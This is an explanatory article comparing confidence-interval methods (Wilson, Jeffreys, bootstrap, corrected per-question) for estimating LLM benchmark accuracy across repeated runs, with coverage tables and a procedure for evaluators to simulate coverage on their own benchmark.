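| Interval | Fixed-set coverage | Population coverage | Width, Gemini 3 Flash | Width, Qwen-Plus | Width, Qwen-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Wilson | 99.6–100% | 60.2–71.5% | 6.8 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
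| Corrected per-question | 91.3–94.5% | 11.7–48.4% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Resampling runs within questions | 86.3–90.5% | 10.8–45.5% | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Question-SD (clustered normal) | 100% | 92.7–94.9% | 12.5 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| One-level bootstrap | 100% | 93.5–94.8% | 12.4 | 16.9 | 18.3 |
| Two-level bootstrap | 100% | 94.9–95.6% | 13.0 | 17.3 | 18.4 |

The formulas predict the pooled Wilson results closely. With five runs, the design effect is 1 + 4ρ, which implies population coverage of about 71%, 67% and 63% for the three models. The simulation gave 71.5%, 66.6% and 60.2%. For the fixed set, pooling inflates the variance by a factor of 1/(1−ρ), which implies 99.8% coverage for Gemini 3 Flash and nearly 100% for the other two.

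Resampling runs within questions has the same bias as the plug-in. With five runs, that bias alone would reduce coverage to 92%. The rest of the shortfall comes from noise in the variance estimate, which also affects the corrected interval. This noise is worst for Qwen-Turbo, because the real model had mixed results on only 5 of the 99 problems. Basing the error bar on four or five questions lowers the corrected interval's coverage to about 92%, close to the 91.3% in the simulation.

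Intervals with excess coverage are wider than necessary. The pooled Wilson interval is twice as wide as the corrected interval for Qwen-Plus and five times as wide for Qwen-Turbo. Because the fixed-set variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, the extra width can be expressed as a number of lost runs. After five runs of Qwen-Plus, the pooled interval is about as wide as a correct fixed-set interval would be after 1.2 runs, so the error bar doesn't reflect the precision gained from the other 3.8 runs.

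Choosing the wrong target causes much larger coverage errors than choosing the wrong method for the right target. The corrected interval for Qwen-Turbo contained the fixed-set accuracy in 91.3% of evaluations but the population accuracy in only 11.7%.

Zhou and colleagues did not test the pooled normal interval, whose coverage came closest to 95% in MathArena's test. But with 495 answers and accuracies between 35% and 81%, it is almost identical to the pooled Wilson interval, so its fixed-set coverage would also have been close to 100%. The Jeffreys-smoothed interval would have had at least 99% coverage, based on the formula for its average variance. The corrected per-question interval, which MathArena did not test, was therefore the best calibrated for the fixed set in this simulation.

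### Single-run scores and the interval score

Arawjo tested intervals to choose the defaults for evalstats. The tests covered small evaluations, with up to 100 items and one result per item. The simulated binary data used 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of pass rate and sample size. Every item in a simulated evaluation had the same pass rate.

A second set of tests used models' real results on large benchmarks. Arawjo treated each model's average over the whole benchmark as its true accuracy and drew small random subsets to stand in for small evaluations. The data came from OpenEval, a public collection of item-level benchmark results, and from six models that Arawjo ran on nine benchmarks.

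Arawjo reports two measures besides average coverage and width. Worst-case coverage is the lowest coverage in any single combination of scenario and sample size. The interval score combines the width of an interval with a penalty for missing the true value. For a 95% interval:

interval score = width + 40 × (distance from the true value to the nearest limit, if the interval misses it)

The multiplier is 2/α, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better. An interval from 60% to 70% scores 10 points if the true accuracy is 65%, and 50 points if it is 71%.

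These are the results for binary data, with widths and interval scores in percentage points:

| Interval | Coverage, simulated | Worst case, simulated | Width, simulated | Interval score, simulated | Coverage, real data | Interval score, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 44.1 | 90.6% | 43.1 |
| Basic bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 43.6 | 91.0% | 42.3 |
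| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 24.4 | 95.8% | 28.5 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 23.9 | 95.6% | 28.9 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 24.8 | 97.5% | 29.4 |

The normal interval's worst-case coverage is so low because the interval has zero width when all results agree. With ten items and a pass rate of 98%, all results agree 82% of the time.

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are almost tied. Jeffreys has a better interval score on simulated data, while Wilson has a better score on real data and a slightly better worst case. Arawjo recommends Wilson because the Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and the package uses a frequentist framework throughout, which is a reasonable tie-breaker but not evidence that Wilson is more accurate.

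The recommendation also does not cover several runs per question. The evalstats package includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves its validation to future work.

The interval score could help show whether the pooled normal interval's misses in MathArena's test came from models with about 99% accuracy or from fitted probabilities such as 99.99%. The table compares the two cases on a benchmark with 30 questions, four runs and the same success probability on every question.

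| True accuracy | Normal: coverage | Normal: interval score | Wilson: coverage | Wilson: interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 14.9 | 97% | 5.0 |
| 99.99% | 1% | 0.4 | 99% | 3.2 |

When the true accuracy is 99%, the normal interval's score is three times as bad as the Wilson interval's, but at 99.99% the normal interval has the better score, even though it contains the true accuracy only 1% of the time.

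The plug-in interval's low coverage looks less serious by the same measure. Suppose scores are normally distributed, accuracy is not extreme, and the variance estimate has no error except its known bias. With four runs, the plug-in interval's score would be only 4% worse than that of a perfectly calibrated interval, while the pooled interval's score would be 71% worse at a ρ of 0.76. This measure penalizes an interval much less for being slightly too narrow than for being twice as wide as necessary. An evaluator for whom a miss is worse than a wide interval could reasonably weigh the two differently.

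### Comparing the tests factor by factor

The three tests differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Arawjo | MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixed-set and population accuracy | Pass rate, or accuracy on the larger benchmark | Fixed-set accuracy |
| Runs per question | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Questions | 99 | Up to 100 | Varies, such as 12 on Apex and 30 on AIME 2026 |
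| Success probabilities | Beta distributions with ρ from 0.59 to 0.96 | Equal for all items in the simulated data | Fitted by an item response model |
| True accuracy | 35%, 64% and 81% | 2% to 98% in the simulated data | Differs by model and benchmark |
| Reported coverage | Separate for each model | Average and worst case | One average per interval |

The largest differences arise because some tests check whether the interval contains accuracy on the fixed set of questions, while others check whether it contains accuracy on the population of questions. In the same simulated evaluations, the question-SD interval had 100% coverage for the fixed set and 92.7–94.9% for the population. MathArena's 96.80% coverage for this interval is for the fixed set only.

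Arawjo's target is closer to population accuracy, because each evaluation uses a random sample of items. With one run per item, the Wilson interval's assumptions hold even when items differ in difficulty, so the number of runs explains why Wilson does well in Arawjo's test and badly for population accuracy in the simulation with five runs.

Fixed-set coverage depends on how much the p_j vary. Arawjo ran each of the six models five times and found a median intraclass correlation of about 0.75 between runs of the same item, almost the same as in Zhou and colleagues' programming data. At that value, pooling overstates the variance by a factor of four, so Wilson's fixed-set coverage should exceed 99.9% for scores that are not extreme. MathArena's 98.83% is lower, perhaps because its fitted probabilities vary too little between questions or because a few unusual pairs pulled down the average.

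MathArena's 87.75% coverage for the plug-in interval falls within the 86.3–90.5% that Zhou and colleagues found for resampling within questions, which uses the same biased variance. The bias is slightly larger with four runs than with five. The two tests therefore give similar results for the plug-in interval and would differ mainly on the pooled normal interval.

Scores near 0% or 100% probably cause that disagreement. The coverage of the normal and Wilson intervals differed by almost 13 percentage points in Arawjo's simulated data, where 7 of the 12 pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. In MathArena's test it differed by 2.8 points. At the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the two intervals would hardly differ. The formulas explain this pattern but don't show how many of MathArena's pairs had extreme scores, though *Beyond Benchmarks* mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 was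 nearly perfect on AIME 2026. It therefore remains a conjecture that cancelling errors explain the pooled normal interval's 95.99% coverage.

The same interval method can have different average coverage on different data. The normal interval's coverage averaged 82.6% on Arawjo's simulated data and 90.6% on the real data, largely because the simulated pass rates were more extreme. Choosing different models or benchmarks could likewise change MathArena's average coverage and which interval came closest to 95%.

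The assumed truth is harder to assess, because real success probabilities need not follow a shape as simple as a beta distribution. Zhou and colleagues checked their distribution by fitting it to half the problems and predicting the share of the remaining problems that a model would pass on all five runs. The predictions were off by 1.6 points for a typical model, averaged over 50 random splits. This is good evidence that the distribution describes these 99 problems, but not that it describes other benchmarks.

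Tests on real results don't need a curve, but they have other problems. When evaluators draw subsets without replacement from a small benchmark, the scores vary less than the usual formulas assume. This is how ordinary intervals reached 99% coverage in one design in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Ye resampled stored answers to each question and notes that this removes any dependence between the original runs. Zhou and colleagues and MathArena's researchers also simulated independent runs, so none of these tests shows how the intervals perform when the results of a whole run shift together.

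### Checking an interval on a particular benchmark

Evaluators can run their own coverage test on an ordinary computer, since it needs no new answers from the model. The results are more relevant than a published average because the simulation can use the benchmark's own size, number of runs and likely scores.

1. Choose the target. For fixed-set accuracy, keep the same p_j in every repetition and compare each interval with their mean. For population accuracy, draw new p_j each time and compare each interval with the mean of the distribution they came from.
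2. Choose several plausible sets of p_j, including some for models that are much stronger or weaker than the one tested.
3. Simulate the planned number of runs and compute all the candidate intervals from the same simulated answers, so that luck affects them equally.
4. Repeat this at several nominal levels, such as 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.
5. For each interval, report the average coverage, the worst case and the average width.
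6. State the simulation error.

It helps to decide beforehand what counts as a good result. Before running the main comparisons, Ye fixed a rule for claiming that a new interval was narrower than its competitors, and then reported that the interval did not meet the rule against one of them.

#### Choosing the success probabilities

Using the observed rates p̂_j in step 2 carries over the plug-in's bias and makes questions look more different than they are. Jeffreys-smoothed rates usually make them look too similar on benchmarks with many very easy or very hard questions. A beta distribution can match the corrected estimates of both W and B. Its two parameters add up to W/B, and the first is the score multiplied by that sum. For the 30-question example, the parameters are 0.32 and 0.16.

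The table applies these three choices to the example and adds the much stronger model from an earlier section, which always solves 20 questions and has a 95% chance of solving each of the other 10. The target is fixed-set accuracy with four runs per question. The coverage figures are calculated for nominal 95% intervals, using a normal approximation in the first three rows.

| Assumed success probabilities | True accuracy | W | Pooled normal coverage | Pooled Wilson coverage |
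|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 65.8% | 0.056 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Smoothed rates | 62.7% | 0.126 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Matched beta distribution | 65.8% on average | 0.075 | About 99.9% | About 99.9% |
| Much stronger model | 98.3% | 0.016 | 87% | 95% |

In the first three rows, both pooled intervals are too wide for the model in the example, although W more than doubles from its lowest value to its highest. The last row shows that the pooled normal interval would be too narrow for a better model on the same benchmark, so the first three rows alone don't establish that it is wide enough in general.

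#### Nominal levels and simulation error

Testing only one nominal level can hide this problem. For the stronger model, the pooled normal interval has 82% coverage at a nominal 80%, but only 87% at a nominal 99%, because a larger multiplier can't widen the zero-width intervals. Kahouadji tested intervals for independent trials at 90%, 95% and 99%, using 9,900 combinations of sample size and success probability at each level.

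The standard error of a simulated coverage figure is √(c(1−c)/R), where c is the coverage and R is the number of repetitions. With 95% coverage and 1,000 repetitions, it is 0.7 percentage points, so a result of 94% is compatible with a true coverage of 95%. With 10,000 repetitions, it falls to 0.2 points. Ye used only 20 repetitions in tests on individual model–benchmark combinations, and an interval that succeeds in all 20 could still have a true coverage of 86%. Unlike Ye's own intervals, most of the intervals for repeated runs have no mathematical guarantee.

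An interval's worst-case coverage usually looks lower than it is, because it is the lowest of many noisy estimates. If an interval had exactly 95% coverage in each of 50 cases, and each case were simulated 1,000 times, the lowest estimate would typically be about 93.4%. Evaluators should rerun the worst case with new random numbers and more repetitions before rejecting an interval because of it.

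A simulation can also include dependence by adding the same random amount, positive or negative, to the log-odds of success on every question in a run. This imitates a run-wide shift. If a small shift sharply lowers an interval's coverage, the interval's good result with independent runs is a weak reason to trust it on a large benchmark.
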